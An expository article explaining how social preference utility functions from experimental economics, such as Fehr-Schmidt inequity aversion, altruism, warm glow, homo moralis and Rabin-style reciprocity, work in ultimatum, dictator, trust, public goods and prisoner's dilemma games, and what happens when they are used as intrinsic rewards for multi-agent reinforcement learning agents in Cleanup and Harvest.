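# Social preference models from experimental economics as reward functions for AI agents

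## Social preferences, economic games and agent rewards

A social preference is a preference that depends on what other people receive, do or intend, as well as on one's own payoff. Experimental economists study social preferences by having people play short games for real money. To explain the results, they write utility functions, which are formulas that assign a number to each possible distribution of the money. AI researchers use some of these formulas to calculate rewards, the numbers that a learning program is trained to maximize.

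A stranger with $20 to divide offers $1 to a second person and keeps $19. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. Most people refuse, which costs them $1 and the stranger $19. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment of this kind. A designer who wants a software agent to refuse such offers or, better, never make them has to express the preference behind these refusals as a number, which the agent will then act on.

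### The games

The game just described is the ultimatum game. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Real players usually offer more and often refuse low offers. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the sum was larger. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) report in *Economic Games* that responders hardly ever refuse offers of 40% or more and almost always refuse offers below 10%.

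In the dictator game, one player has $10 and chooses how much of it to give to a second player. Unlike in the ultimatum game, the second player can't refuse the split. A player who cares only about money would give nothing, but people give 30% on average. About a third keep everything, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more. Dictators give less when they have to earn the money first, though still more than nothing. The figure is 40% in the ultimatum game, which suggests that proposers there are partly protecting themselves against a refusal. Dictators face no refusal, so this motive can't explain why they give 30%.

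In the trust game, the first player risks money on the second player's honesty. In the simplest version, the first player can keep 3, which ends the game, or send it to the second player, in which case the experimenter multiplies it to 12. The second player then either splits the 12 equally or keeps it all. Game theorists solve the game by working backwards from the second player's choice. A selfish second player would keep all 12, so the first player should expect 0 from trusting and keep the 3. In the fuller version, where players choose how much to send and return, first players typically send half of what they have and second players return a little over a third of the multiplied sum.

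In a public goods game with four players, each might start with 10 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Each token contributed returns only half a token to its contributor, so each player does best by contributing nothing. If all four do this, each finishes with 10 tokens instead of the 20 they would have had with full contribution. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free-rider finishes with 25 tokens and the others with 15 each.

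Two players and two moves are enough for the same conflict, and that is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Thielmann and colleagues use as their example, it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 7 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both would do better if they both cooperated, getting 5 each instead of 3. A situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma.

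All of these predictions assume that players want only money, which game theory doesn't require. A utility function is a numerical record of what someone prefers, so, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, a player who gives up money for another's sake can be rational. Interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology, distinguishes the "given matrix", which holds the payoffs set by the rules, from the "effective matrix", which holds the same outcomes as the player values them. McKee, Gemp and colleagues applied this distinction to machines in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A player in the table above who cares about the total that both players earn values mutual cooperation at 10, one-sided defection at 8 and mutual defection at 6. Cooperating is better by 10 to 8 if the other cooperates and by 8 to 6 if the other defects, so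 this player no longer faces a dilemma, even though the monetary payoffs are the same.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually as probabilities. In most of the worlds discussed here, the agent has to act on a partial observation of the state.

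The agent's aim is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent can learn a policy in two main ways. In Q-learning, it estimates the total reward each action will bring in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random to explore. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward.

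A designer can give an agent a social preference by adding an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic reward that the task provides. The agent then learns from the sum of the two. In McKee and colleagues' terms, the extrinsic reward corresponds to the given matrix and the sum to the effective matrix. For instance, an agent designed to avoid unequal outcomes still earns reward for collecting apples or coins, but loses some for every gap between what it collects and what the others collect.

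Learning gets harder when several agents learn at the same time. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, which changes as they change their policies. An action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now because another agent has learned to exploit it. The usual shortcut is to ignore this and let each agent learn as though it were alone. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and describe it as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents never reason about one another's learning.

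### Why selfish learners usually defect

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection always scores higher than cooperation. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can respond to a defection by defecting, and strategies such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. But such equilibria are "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximize their own reward, according to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024).

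In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained two agents on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each agent repeatedly adjusting its policy to raise its own expected reward. Over 50 training runs, the agents ended up in mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2 per step. Mutual cooperation would have given each agent −1.

A model in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows the reason most clearly. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. The first minus the second is r. If a player cooperates slightly more often, each extra unit of cooperation lowers its payoff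 by c, while the partner's response raises it by b times the partner's r. More cooperation therefore benefits the player only if the partner's r is greater than c/b. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Strategies drawn at random have an r of zero on average, so cooperating more initially lowers the payoff for most learners. They cooperate less, and the chance of cooperating after a defection collapses across the whole population.

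Agents usually learn to defect, but not always. In the same model, 2,500 agents with identical learning rates all converged on permanent defection. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave each agent its own learning rate, the population instead settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs. This happened because slow learners kept their high reciprocity until forgiving agents had died out and reciprocity became advantageous. Q-learners can also cooperate. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), agents with no memory of past play cooperated over a wide range of payoffs, though they returned to defection at irregular intervals. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge on a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that went well and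 switches after one that went badly.

A different learning rule can also produce cooperation. Foerster and colleagues built agents that take into account how their own behaviour will change what the other agent learns next. Two such agents learned to play tit-for-tat, even though each was maximising only its own reward. Showing that a social preference produced cooperation therefore requires a baseline of selfish agents with the same learning rule and payoffs.

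### Dilemmas played out over time

People in a real fishery cooperate by fishing less week after week, not by making a single choice, and they have to learn how. To model this, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma played over many steps in which cooperating is a learned course of behaviour.

The definition starts from a game with states and many steps, plus two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Researchers play these policies against each other, record the long-run payoffs, and fill in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state,

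- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other,
- and either T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

What counts as cooperation or defection is partly the researcher's decision. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Leibo and colleagues classified an agent's behaviour by how often it fired the beam. They compared Gathering with a hunting game called Wolfpack. Both games can be reduced to a prisoner's dilemma payoff table, yet a change that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other. The table evidently omits an important factor, which is how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn.

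Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extend the definition to any number of players. They compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Everyone must do better under full cooperation than under full defection, and cooperators must do better in a cooperative group than when defectors exploit them. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps the two-player definition but applies its inequalities to each agent separately, which allows for unequal payoffs.

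Hughes and colleagues also provided the two simulated worlds that much of the later work relies on. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of the grid and receives a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in an orchard at a rate that depends on how clean a distant river is. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the surface. Apple growth falls linearly as waste increases and stops at that saturation point. Each episode starts just past it, so an agent has to clean the river before any apples can grow. Cleaning earns no reward and requires leaving the orchard, so each agent does best by staying among the apples while the others clean.

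Harvest is a commons problem, where cooperation means holding back. An apple can grow back in an empty spot only if there are other apples within two squares. The probability at each step is 0.005 with one apple nearby, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. An agent that strips a patch bare gets its apples at once, but no more grow there for the rest of the episode.

In both worlds, agents can also punish each other by firing a beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, the value of 50 apples, while a miss subtracts nothing. Each hit therefore takes 51 off the collective return, which is the sum of the extrinsic rewards that all agents earn in an episode. A group can enforce good behaviour this way and still end up with a lower return.

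To check that these worlds are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest they blocked some agents from picking in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean. The payoffs followed the order required for a social dilemma. Ordinary selfish learners then failed in both worlds. McKee and colleagues saw the same failure in their own versions. Their agents at first fined one another so much that their returns were negative. The agents soon learned to stop, but they never learned to look after the river or reliably spare the apples.

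### Two reasons to borrow the formulas

Hughes and colleagues aim to understand which individual tendencies lead groups of people to cooperate. They also aim to build agents with those tendencies, hoping the agents will handle complicated social situations as people do.

Modelling people and building cooperative agents call for different evidence. A formula meant to model people has to match what they do, including when they fail to cooperate, and it should be simple. Du and colleagues describe modellers in this tradition as looking for the smallest set of general assumptions that will produce cooperation. An engineer can use a formula that doesn't describe anyone, provided the agents cooperate and keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners. A high collective return in Cleanup is useful evidence for the engineer, but it is weak evidence for a model of people until someone compares the agents'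 behaviour with that of human players.

The two aims also lead to different views of the obvious alternative, which is to reward every agent for the group's total. For a modeller, this would assume cooperation instead of explaining how it arises among individuals with their own interests. An engineer could use it, but it has practical drawbacks. Each agent is also rewarded for what others do, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and some agents stop contributing. Hughes and colleagues add that the problem grows with the number of agents, that the designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, and that agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular partners.

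### Fitting choices and searching for them

An economist fits the weights in a social preference formula to choices people have already made. When the same formula is an agent's reward function, the weights are already set, and the agent searches for the behaviour that scores highest.

In a dictator game played with $10 in whole dollars, the dictator has 11 possible choices. A utility function works if it ranks those 11 about as people do, and the values it gives to situations nobody faced in the laboratory don't affect the fit. An agent in Cleanup chooses from about nine actions, 1,000 times in a row. It will try things that no experimenter thought of, and if the utility function used as its reward gives a high value to something absurd, training pushes the agent towards it.

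A penalty on unequal payoffs is zero when two players have 10 each, and also when both have nothing, which is the result of a refusal in the ultimatum game. A person who turns down a dollar in that game has no other way to close the gap. In Harvest, an agent that has fallen 49 apples behind can pick more apples, wait for the leader to slow down, or fire the beam once, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the leader's. The beam closes the gap in a single step, and nothing in the penalty itself favours the slower routes.

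The size of the rewards also matters for a learning agent, because the agent adds them up over time. In a one-off choice without risk, only the ranking of outcomes matters, so an economist could replace every utility with its square root without changing any prediction. For example, if an agent's reward is the number of apples it gets, then, ignoring discounting, it prefers three apples on one step and none on another to one apple on each step, by 3 to 2. If its reward is the square root of that number, it prefers one apple on each step, by 2 to about 1.7. Both reward functions rank zero, one and three apples in the same order. A formula that fits one-off choices well can therefore leave open how an agent should trade one step against another, and the designer has to decide this because the data don't determine it.

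## The economists' models and what they predict on paper

Each model below starts from a player's own payoff and adds a term, such as a penalty for unequal payoffs, a fraction of what others get, or a bonus for giving. Economists designed most of these terms to explain behavior in the same few laboratory games, so the models tend to make similar predictions for those games. Their predictions differ in other situations that a learning agent will run into, such as whether to cooperate with someone who is defecting.

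Two games make the comparison easier. One is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other is a four-player public goods game in which each unit put into the pot returns 0.4 to every player. A player therefore loses 0.6 on each unit contributed, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

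### Inequity aversion

The formula that Hughes and colleagues later adapted for agents comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here Uᵢ is player i's utility, xᵢ is player i's payoff and xⱼ is the other player's payoff. Each "max" term equals the payoff gap if that gap is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The weight α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the loss felt when the other player has more, and β measures advantageous inequity aversion, the loss felt when the other player has less.

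With n players, player i compares payoffs with each of the others separately, adds up the gaps, and divides by the number of others:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The division stops the penalties from growing with the size of the group. Inequality among the other players doesn't affect a player's utility. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that α is at least as large as β because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

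In the ultimatum game, an offer of $1 out of $20 is worth 1 − 18α to the responder and a refusal is worth 0, so the responder refuses if α is above 1/18. In general, the responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a third of the money when α is 1 and stays below half however large α gets.

The upper limit on β follows from what a player does when ahead, where the two-player formula simplifies to (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ. At β = 0.5, the player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player's own money has no weight, so throwing a dollar away does not lower utility. Above 1, the player would rather burn the dollar than keep it. Fehr and Schmidt consider this very implausible for people and exclude it. They put no upper limit on α. Spiteful behavior is quite believable in a player who is behind, and one with α = 4 will give up a dollar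 if this takes at least $1.25 from the player ahead.

A learning algorithm doesn't enforce the limit on β, so the designer of an agent has to. The limit also depends on the division by n − 1. If a designer leaves the division out, an agent that is ahead of four others will start destroying its own reward once β exceeds 0.25.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and leaves no gap. A player who switches to defection gets 5 while the other gets 0, an outcome worth 5 − 5β to the defector. Cooperating is at least as good if 5 − 5β ≤ 3, which means β is at least 0.4. When both players meet this condition, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the weights, because a player who switches to cooperation alone gets 0 and falls 5 behind, which is worth −5α, compared with 1 for continuing to defect.

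The order of moves can determine which of the two equilibria the players reach. If one player moves first and the second has a β above 0.4, the second player copies the first player's move. Even a completely selfish first mover who knows this will cooperate, and gets 3 instead of 1.

In the public goods game, suppose that everyone contributes everything. A player who holds back one unit gains 0.6 in money but is 1 ahead of each of the other three, which reduces the player's utility by β. Full contribution therefore needs a β of at least 0.6. If nobody else contributes, putting in one unit costs the player 0.6 and leaves them 1 behind everyone else, which reduces their utility by a further α, so no inequity-averse player will contribute alone.

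A single selfish player is enough to stop all contributions in this group. Suppose one of the four contributes nothing and the other three contribute equally. If one of these three holds back a unit, that player gains 0.6 in money, loses 2β/3 in utility from getting ahead of the two other contributors, and regains α/3 in utility from closing part of the gap to the free-rider. The player keeps contributing only if 2β/3 − α/3 is at least 0.6. Since α is at least as large as β, the left side is at most β/3, which is less than a third. No permitted weights satisfy the condition, and Fehr and Schmidt prove that the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

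The prediction reverses if players can pay to reduce one another's payoffs after seeing the contributions. The same strong dislike of being behind that makes contributors give up in the game without punishment now makes their threat to punish free-riders believable. Fehr and Schmidt show that one punisher can sustain full contribution from three selfish players. The punisher needs a β of at least 0.6 and, if α is 4, must be able to take one unit from a free-rider at a cost of less than about 0.27 units.

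The same preferences can also produce behaviour that looks entirely selfish. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) describe a version of the ultimatum game in which two responders compete for an offer of 3% of the money. If both accept, chance decides who gets it. Suppose each responder would refuse anything below 40% when facing the proposer alone. A responder who expects the other to accept can't prevent a lopsided outcome by refusing, and so takes the chance of getting 3%. An observer who saw only this game would wrongly conclude that neither responder cared about fairness.

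In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the penalty for being ahead grows in proportion to the gap, so a dictator with β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with β above 0.5 gives exactly half. The model can't account for the third of dictators who give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this problem and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead isn't linear.

### Shares, totals and the worst-off player

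Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, whose title stands for equity, reciprocity and competition, replace the separate comparisons with a single one, the player's share of the total:

Uᵢ = f(xᵢ, shareᵢ), where shareᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The function f rises with the player's own payoff. For a given payoff, f also rises with the player's share of the total until that share reaches 1/n, the equal split, and then falls. If the total is zero, the share counts as 1/n.

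With two players, the share model is much like inequity aversion, but with three the models can differ. Suppose one player gets 5 and the other two get either 5 each or 10 and 0. The first player's share is a third either way, so the share model rates the two outcomes equally for that player. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the second outcome is worse by 2.5α + 2.5β.

The share model specifies only the general shape of f, so it gives no threshold for the two test games until someone chooses a specific function. It also works poorly when rewards can be negative. After a few hits with the beam in Harvest, the group's total may be close to zero or below it, and a share of such a total means little.

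Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, object to the evidence economists had used to support both models. In the games that inspired those models, players could give up money to lower someone else's payoff only in ways that reduced inequality, and those who did so usually also had a reason to retaliate. Refusing a low offer is therefore equally consistent with inequity aversion and revenge.

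Their own two-player formula covers several motives, depending on the values of its weights:

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff

The weight w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind. If the other player has "misbehaved", w falls by θ. Competitive players, who want to be as far ahead as possible, have negative values of both ρ and σ. Inequity aversion corresponds to a positive ρ and a negative σ, and setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. Players with these preferences always like others to have more, though they care less about those who are ahead of them.

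The sign of σ matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma. A player needs a ρ of at least 0.4, the same threshold as before, to answer cooperation with cooperation. Cooperating with a defector gives the player 0 and the defector 5, which is worth 5σ to the player, while defecting is worth 1. A player with σ of at least 0.2 therefore cooperates even with a defector. If both players meet both conditions, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but each player is easy to exploit. The θ term can restore protection against exploitation by pushing the weight on the other player's payoff back below 0.2 after a defection. The simple formula doesn't define misbehaviour, though, so an agent's designer would have to define it.

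For larger groups, Charness and Rabin add a special concern for whoever has least:

Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · xᵢ + λ · [δ · min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ) · (x₁ + … + xₙ)]

The weight λ is how much the player cares about the group's welfare relative to their own payoff. The weight δ divides that concern between the worst-off player's payoff and the total. With δ = 0.25, a player in the public goods game contributes if λ is at least 0.52 when everyone else contributes fully, but λ must be at least 0.67 when nobody else contributes. The threshold is higher for a lone contributor because contributing makes them the worst-off player and so lowers the minimum payoff, which the formula gives extra weight.

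### Altruism and beliefs about altruism

The simplest model values the other player's payoff at a constant rate a:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + a · xⱼ

In the public goods game, contributing a unit lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' payoffs by 1.2 in total. An altruist who puts weight a on each of the others' payoffs contributes if 1.2a is at least 0.6, so a must be at least 0.5. This threshold is the same whatever the other players contribute.

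The prisoner's dilemma produces an odder result. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 and gives the other player 3, so it needs an a of at least 2/3. Cooperating with a defector costs only 1 and gives the other player 4, so an a of 1/4 is enough. An altruist with a = 0.5 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is the reverse of how most people would expect a decent person to behave. (A weight of 2/3 here describes the same preference as a weight of 0.4 in Charness and Rabin's formula, where the weights on the two payoffs add up to 1. It is an easy mistake to copy a number from one formula into the other.)

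In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) used a similar prisoner's dilemma to argue that pure altruism doesn't explain why people often cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. In this game, any altruist willing to cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector.

The argument depends on the payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) compares the temptation to defect against a cooperator with the loss from cooperating with a defector. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and one-sided defection pays 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. The temptation is then 1 and the loss is 2. For an altruist with a = 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 3. This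 altruist therefore matches the other player's move, and will cooperate if the chance that the other cooperates is above one third.

In this kind of game, cooperation depends on both how altruistic players are and how altruistic they believe others to be. Hashidate proves that when the loss is larger than the temptation, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruism is distributed among the players. In a further version of the model, players who doubt their own beliefs lean towards pessimism. In the example, someone who believes there is a 50% chance of cooperation but acts as though it were 30% will defect. Below a certain level of confidence, cooperation breaks down even among players whose beliefs would otherwise support it.

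A more flexible form of altruism, which Fehr and Charness include in their review, also lets the player care about how evenly the money is divided:

Uᵢ = [(1 − a) · xᵢᵏ + a · xⱼᵏ]^(1/k), with k no greater than 1

When k is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. As k falls, the smaller of the two payoffs counts for more, and in the limit only the smaller one counts. But no value of k makes utility fall when the other player's payoff rises, so neither form of altruism can explain why anyone refuses an offer in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Charness make a related point about social value orientation, a psychological measure of how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. It classifies a person as either generous or competitive, so it misses people who are generous when ahead and hostile when behind.

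### Warm glow and homo moralis

An altruist wants the recipient to be better off and doesn't mind who pays for it. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, allows for donors who also enjoy the giving itself. The utility function has three arguments:

Uᵢ = U(xᵢ, G, gᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what the donor spends on their own consumption, G is the total that everyone gives to the public good, and gᵢ is the donor's own gift. A pure altruist cares about xᵢ and G, while a donor moved only by warm glow cares about xᵢ and gᵢ.

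Suppose someone gives $20 to a charity, and the government then taxes this person $5 and gives the money to the same charity. A pure altruist cuts the gift to $15, which leaves both private consumption and the charity's income unchanged. A donor who feels a warm glow from giving would lose some of it by cutting the gift to $15, and so will usually give somewhat more than that.

In the public goods game, the simplest warm-glow model adds an amount w to a player's utility for each unit contributed. Each unit has a net cost of 0.6, so a player contributes if w is at least 0.6, and as with altruism, it doesn't matter what the others do. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 or a player with a warm glow of 0.6 will contribute every unit even when the other three players contribute nothing, whereas an inequity-averse player with a β of 0.6 will stop contributing. Warm glow also doesn't depend on what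 a gift achieves. A glow above 1 per unit would keep players contributing even if the pot paid nothing back to anyone.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) takes another approach, in which players ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do:

U(s, t) = (1 − κ) · π(s, t) + κ · π(s, s)

The function π gives the player's material payoff, s is the player's own strategy and t is the other player's. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. The second term is the payoff the player would get if the other player used strategy s too. Alger and Weibull derived this from a model of evolution. When people are more likely than chance to interact with others of their own type, natural selection favours a κ equal to the strength of that tendency.

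In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. If players can't randomize between the two moves, cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator once κ is at least 0.5. The player will cooperate even with a defector once κ reaches one third, so this player too can be exploited.

To apply the formula to a world like Cleanup, an agent has to ask what would happen if everyone followed its whole policy, such as cleaning whenever the river is dirtier than a certain level. Asking this about a single action would rule out both of the jobs the group needs, because nobody would pick apples if all five agents always cleaned the river, and no apples would grow if all five always picked them.

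### Reciprocity

The models so far, apart from the θ term, ignore why the other player did something. Reciprocity is the wish to return kindness with kindness and harm with harm, so a model of it needs a measure of kindness. Rabin defines player i's kindness to player j as

kᵢ = (xⱼ − fair payoff) / (highest xⱼ − lowest xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is what i's choice gives j, assuming that j does what i expects. The highest and lowest values are the most and the least that i could have given. The fair payoff lies halfway between the most and the least that i could have given without waste, meaning without choosing an outcome that some alternative would have improved for one player at no cost to the other. If i had no influence over j's payoff, kindness is zero. Otherwise it lies between −1 and 1/2. Player i then maximizes

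Uᵢ = xᵢ + k̃ⱼ · (1 + kᵢ)

where k̃ⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. If that number is positive, i gains by being kind in return, and if it's negative, i gains by being unkind.

When both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate and expect this of each other, each gives the other 3 and could have given 0. The fair payoff is 1.5, so each player's kindness is 1/2. Cooperating is worth 3 + 0.75 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.25, where the second term comes from kindness, so the players defect. Dividing all the payoffs by four leaves the kindness terms unchanged and makes both choices worth 1.5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if the stakes are at most a quarter of those in the table. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, since each player sees the other as unkind and wants to be unkind in return.

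This sensitivity to stakes is deliberate, because Rabin wanted fairness to matter less when acting fairly means giving up more material payoff. It is awkward for machine learning, where engineers often rescale rewards for technical reasons. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change the predictions of inequity aversion, but in Rabin's model it can turn cooperators into defectors.

Rabin's model also treats both players as moving at once. In a game with turns, it can accept as an equilibrium a second mover who would cooperate even after the first mover had defected. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, fix this by having players revise their beliefs about one another's kindness after every move. Their utility function is

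Uᵢ = xᵢ + Y · Σⱼ kᵢⱼ · k̃ⱼᵢ

The term kᵢⱼ is i's kindness to j, k̃ⱼᵢ is how kind i believes j is to i, and Y is the strength of i's reciprocity. Kindness here is the payoff given minus the fair payoff, in money. As Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out, the last term is in dollars squared, so the right value of Y depends on the currency. If every payoff is ten times larger, the reciprocity term is a hundred times larger. Higher stakes therefore make reciprocity stronger, whereas in Rabin's model they make it weaker.

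Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also leave wasteful options out when they calculate the fair payoff. Suppose that a player can cooperate, defect, or do something ruinous that lowers the other player's payoff by 1,000. If the ruinous option counted, defection would look generous by comparison. Without a rule like this, an agent in Harvest could count as kind just for not using its beam on other agents.

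In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) combine intentions with a concern for outcomes. They began by asking 111 people at two universities in Zurich to rate how kind various divisions of 10 francs were, on a scale from −100 to +100. When the person dividing the money could choose any split, keeping 8 and giving 2 scored −71.9. When that was the only possible split, it scored −31.5, and in a case where the divider couldn't have offered more, it scored −9.1. Intentions affected the ratings, but people rated the split as somewhat unkind even when the divider had no choice.

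In their model, the kindness of player j is a product:

kindness = ϑ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The gap is positive when j leaves i with more than j keeps. The intention factor ϑ is 1 when j acted fully intentionally and smaller when j had little choice. Player i's utility is i's own payoff plus the sum of r · kindness · response over the points at which i moves. Here r is the strength of i's reciprocity, and the response is how much i's move raises or lowers j's payoff.

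Many of these preferences can lead to conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more, so seeing it doesn't reveal which preference is behind it. Inequity-averse players cooperate conditionally because they don't want to earn less than others, and reciprocal players because they want to repay kindness. Players with social-welfare preferences can do so too, as can altruists with some payoffs.

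Rabin describes a game that can distinguish some of these motives, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player is forced to cooperate. A reciprocal player defects, having no reason to reward cooperation that wasn't chosen. An inequity-averse player with a β above 0.4 still cooperates, because the payoffs are the same.

### What a reward function has to observe

A designer who uses one of these formulas as a reward has to calculate it at every step from the information available. The table lists the information each model requires and the smallest weight at which it supports full cooperation in the two test games.

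| Model | The reward depends on | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | own action | w ≥ 2 for cooperating | w ≥ 0.6 per unit |
| Altruism | everyone's payoffs | a ≥ 2/3 | a ≥ 0.5 |
| Inequity aversion | everyone's payoffs | β ≥ 0.4 | β ≥ 0.6 |
| Share of the total | own payoff and the group's total | depends on f | depends on f |
| Homo moralis | own payoff, and the payoff if all did the same | κ ≥ 0.5 | κ ≥ 0.5 |
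| Reciprocity (Rabin) | payoffs, available options and beliefs | payoffs at most a quarter as large | two-player model |

Warm glow is the easiest to calculate, because an agent always knows what it has done. Models that use payoffs are easy to calculate in a simulation, where the program records everyone's payoffs, and harder when agents can't see what others earn. For homo moralis, the designer also has to work out or simulate what the agent would have earned if others had acted as it did.

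Reciprocity raises a more basic difficulty. An ordinary reward in reinforcement learning is a function of the state of the world and the actions taken. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger analyse a sequential prisoner's dilemma that shows why this isn't enough. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The first player has cooperated, and the second has to decide how to reply.

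The first player's kindness depends on what reply he expected. If he was sure that she would cooperate, he meant to give her 1, but if he was sure that she would defect, he was willing to let her have 2 at his own expense, which is kinder. If she thinks he expected her to cooperate with probability p, she sees his kindness as 1 − p/2. Cooperating then gives her a utility of 1 + Y(1 − p/2) and defecting gives her 2 − Y(1 − p/2), so she cooperates if Y(2 − p) is greater than 1. With Y = 0.75, she cooperates if she thinks he was sure she would defect, and defects if she thinks he was sure she would cooperate.

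The state, past moves, available actions and payoffs are identical in the two cases. A reward on states and actions therefore cannot rank cooperation above defection in one case and below it in the other, as it would need to. Rabin makes the same argument about a couple choosing between an opera and a boxing match, and concludes that no change to the payoffs attached to the actions can reproduce these preferences.

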